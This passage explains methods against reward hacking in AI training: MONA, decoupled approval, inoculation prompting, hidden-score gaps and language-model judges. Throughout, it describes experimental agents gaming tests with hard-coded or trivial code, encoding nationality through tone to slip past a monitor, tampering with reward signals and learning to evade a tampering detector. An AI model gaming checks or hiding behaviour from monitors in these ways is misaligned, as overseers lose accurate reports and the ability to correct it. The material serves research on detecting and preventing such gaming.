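In ordinary training, the extra 0.3 from the second step outweighs the overseer's preference of 0.2, so the agent learns to repeat the easy test. Under MONA, only the overseer's preference counts, so the agent learns to vary the tests. If the overseer rated both sets equally, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

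MONA does not help when one action is enough to game the measure. The agent still earns reward for the tests its function passes, so it could write the two hard-coded lines in the second step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this loophole in their coding task, but argue that single-step gaming is usually easier to detect, provided the designer makes each step small enough to judge. The agent also still gains by misleading the overseer about the current action. It can also stumble on a multi-step exploit if the first step happens to earn approval, for example because repeated easy tests contain fewer mistakes than varied ones.

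### Three experiments and a failed shortcut

Farquhar and colleagues ran a coding experiment much like this example, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another model rated the agent's tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward counted towards the first step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was gaming the task heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on their own tests and lower on held-out ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so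 the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often a normal coding agent would do this.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set the correct answers so that nationality predicted all of them, while income minus expenses predicted 70 percent of them. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this without triggering the monitor, by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

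The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide it. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the agent still conveyed it through tone.

The third experiment was a small grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. A longer planning horizon made this more likely. With noise added to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, the agent performed well without gaming at some horizons.

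Replacing the overseer's prediction with an actual result undid the benefit. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. This rules out some of the step labels that are easiest to produce for MONA, such as those made by sampling continuations and counting how many succeed. It also conflicts with hindsight ratings, which deliberately include the outcome. Hindsight can expose a false promise in a single answer, but over several steps it can also reward a plan that only makes the outcome look good.

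### What MONA costs, and an attempt to extend it

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognize that the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. Such an agent can still do more than copy people. If the approval is the expected future reward under an expert's policy, and training works perfectly, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA's benefits did not justify this limitation for the systems of the time, and they recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for systems whose gaming people can no longer detect.

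The only follow-up so far, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), leaves the main practical question open. Heath repackaged the code for the grid game and checked the released results for a neural-network agent. After ordinary training, the agent gamed the measure in 91.5 percent of games. After training with MONA, it never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of games. These figures come from the original researchers' data, so they aren't an independent replication of the training.

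Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best of these runs also showed no gaming, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to game its score, so the absence of gaming here is almost no evidence about whether an imperfect overseer is safe.

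### Decoupled approval: rating an action the agent didn't take

An agent may also be able to corrupt the rating of the action it is taking. MONA does not prevent this, because the gain comes in the same step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem by drawing two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

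Suppose the agent can either do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved rating | Rating received when the agent takes this action and asks about it | Average rating received when the agent asks about it and draws its action separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
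| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the usual arrangement, pressing the button is rated ten times as high as working. The agent still presses the button half the time with decoupling, but this raises the ratings of both actions by 5 on average, so working is still rated 1 point higher. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the advantages, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't. The corruption still adds noise, because any single rating is either right or 10 points too high.

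The proof needs two strong assumptions. The supervisor's approval has to be accurate and take account of an action's later effects, because training ignores later ratings. The corruption also has to add the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. A message that persuades the supervisor to approve of messages like itself would break the second assumption, because it raises the ratings of some actions and not others. If the corruption replaces every rating with a constant, as when a checking program is rewritten to always report success, the agent gains nothing by it but can't learn anything either. Uesato and colleagues admit that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. The supervisor also has a harder job, because they have to imagine the effects of an action that never happened.

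The method still worked in a simulated 3D world where some of the corruption probably broke the second assumption. The agent collected apples. The simulation stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was nearly ideal.

| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true reward |
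|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6 | 14.8 |

In the last row, an agent with nothing to gain still knocked the blocks out of place in 6 percent of episodes, so decoupled approval left no sign of deliberate tampering. Most of the improvement came from training on immediate approval, which removed the incentive to go looking for the blocks. Decoupling then removed the incentive to use the blocks when the agent happened to pass them. With Q-learning, decoupling only reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Each result is an average over just two training runs.

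Monitors often fail once they affect the reward, and so did this detector. It caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

### Inoculation prompting: limiting the spread

A developer who can't close a loophole can still try to limit what else the model learns from it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model in coding environments that it could game, and it began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It misbehaved less in those situations when they told it during training that the exploit was allowed. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and the developer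 removes the permission before people use the model.

One explanation is that the permission changes what the model learns from the reward. A model rewarded for doing something forbidden may become more willing to break rules in general. If its instructions allow the exploit, it breaks no rule by using it.

The model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study still learned to game its tests, so inoculation doesn't make the displayed measure more accurate. Permission to game the tests may even encourage gaming. In *HACKTRACE*, when the tests were read-only, shortcuts nearly disappeared once the researchers removed the instructions that invited them.

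Later work questions how much of the improvement is real. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of wider misbehaviour, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. Maxime Riché and nielsrolf make a related point about inoculation in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026). A model trained with a special instruction may learn to misbehave only when it sees that instruction or something like it. It would then behave well in tests without the instruction, even if a user's request could bring the misbehaviour back. Qi and colleagues' model misbehaved mainly when it could see a grader, which shows that such triggers can occur.

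A developer can check for this by testing the model with prompts that resemble the training instruction, and by training a second model with an unrelated instruction instead. If the second model also behaves well without its instruction, the permission in the original instruction does not explain the first model's good behavior.

### Why a gap between visible and hidden scores proves little

None of these designs prevents all gaming, so developers also need to detect it. They can start by comparing visible and hidden scores, but the gap can be large even when hardly any agents have tried to cheat.

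*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with eight attempts at each. In the 21 tasks where scores on provided and hidden cases could be compared, the final work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases, on a scale from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best achievable result. Only 38 of the 2,912 attempts, or 1.3 percent, contained a deliberate exploit. Even if all 38 had been in those 21 tasks and each had produced a gap of 100 points, they would explain only about 1.6 of the 18 points.

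The gap depended strongly on how the task's author had chosen the hidden cases:

| Provided cases compared with hidden cases | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 |
| Different by design | 23.8 |

Two tasks required models to work on new machines or in new regions, and their gaps were 67 to 70 points. These gaps mainly reflect the difficulty of the transfer. Without these two tasks, the overall average gap falls from 18 to 12 points.

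The 1.3 percent leaves out some behaviour that counts as gaming under this definition. In one task, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that ran them, which raised the visible score without serving the goal. Cole and colleagues describe this as a failure to look beyond the provided cases, not as an exploit. The audit therefore shows that outright cheating was rare, but the amount of overfitting remains uncertain.

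The agents were poor judges of the problem. When asked to forecast their scores, they predicted an average gap of 5.5 points. Telling them to check every change against the provided cases made them more cautious but did not improve their hidden scores, because the checks covered the same cases as before. The visible score was still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice.

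OWE-Bench's controls also stopped agents from raising their scores by tampering with the scorer. Before accepting a task, the team told agents to maximise the score without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the scoring code. In the main experiment, a separate machine scored a frozen copy of each submission with a clean copy of the checking code. Language models then read every attempt, and people checked each exploit that counted.

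### Tracking the excess gap during training

If hidden tests are harder than visible ones, a developer can correct for the difference by measuring how trusted solutions do on both. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on many tasks, and an experienced programmer has solved each one without seeing any tests. The programmer's solutions pass 96 percent of the visible tests and 90 percent of the hidden ones. Their failures are due to ambiguous requirements and strict time limits, which affect the hidden tests more. The agent's excess gap is the difference between its visible and hidden pass rates, minus these 6 points.

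| Training step | Visible tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) | Gap | Excess over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 33 | 7 | 1 |
| 200 | 58 | 51 | 7 | 1 |
| 400 | 72 | 62 | 10 | 4 |
| 600 | 85 | 63 | 22 | 16 |
| 800 | 93 | 58 | 35 | 29 |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, score the reference solutions on both sets of tests and record their gap.
2. At regular intervals, score the agent on both sets, using a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't reach.
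3. Pause when the excess is clearly larger than the measurement error. With 1,000 independent tests in each set, the standard error of the excess at step 400 is about 2.4 points, so a limit of 5 points is reasonable. The run passes it at step 600.
4. Inspect the solutions with the largest gaps, along with a random sample of the others.
5. If the agent has been gaming the tests, close the loophole and restart from step 400. If it has made honest mistakes, add visible tests that cover them.

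If the hidden score falls while the visible score rises, a developer should stop the run without waiting for the inspection, because more training is making the agent worse at its job, whatever the reason. In the table, this happens between steps 600 and 800.

The reference corrects for unfair or unusually hard tests, but not for ordinary mistakes, such as the attempted repair that misreads "12h" in the duration task. Agents also tend to have larger gaps on tasks they can only partly do. If the developer has honest but imperfect programs with similar visible scores, comparing the agent with those would be fairer.

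The hidden tests also become less reliable when the developer uses them repeatedly to choose between versions. The developer should therefore act only on clear improvements, as the Ladder does, and save another set of tests for the final evaluation.

### What a language-model judge adds

The developer can ask a language model to inspect the code. Gabor and colleagues compared language-model judges with hidden tests in EvilGenie, which uses 154 hard programming problems. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers held back up to ten tests per problem. The researchers then checked by hand every submission that any detection method had flagged.

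Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Half of them were gaming the tests:

| What the submission turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaming, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Correct but too slow | 3 |
| An honest attempt that missed a special case | 1 |

In three cases, Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. Some agents hard-coded answers to a few visible tests but failed other visible tests, so a developer who checks only submissions that pass all the visible tests would miss this hard-coding.

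The judges did better. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and caught every known case of gaming. It also correctly classed submissions as legitimate when they had failed a hidden test through an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues therefore found that hidden tests added very little to a judge's verdict.

This is encouraging, but the sample contained only 12 confirmed cases of gaming. The researchers also didn't examine every unflagged submission, so they could have overlooked gaming that both the judges and the tests missed. On the nine problems with ambiguous requirements or faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cases. In both, the agent had written wrong code to satisfy an incorrect test, and GPT-5 classified this as an ordinary mistake because it wasn't shown the tests. Showing it the tests might fix this. Short competition problems are also easy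 to read in full. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which judges did substantially worse on changes to larger software projects.

Developers still need hidden tests even with an excellent judge, because they also need to know how well the program works. The tests can measure this at every checkpoint for much less than it costs to have a model read all the code.
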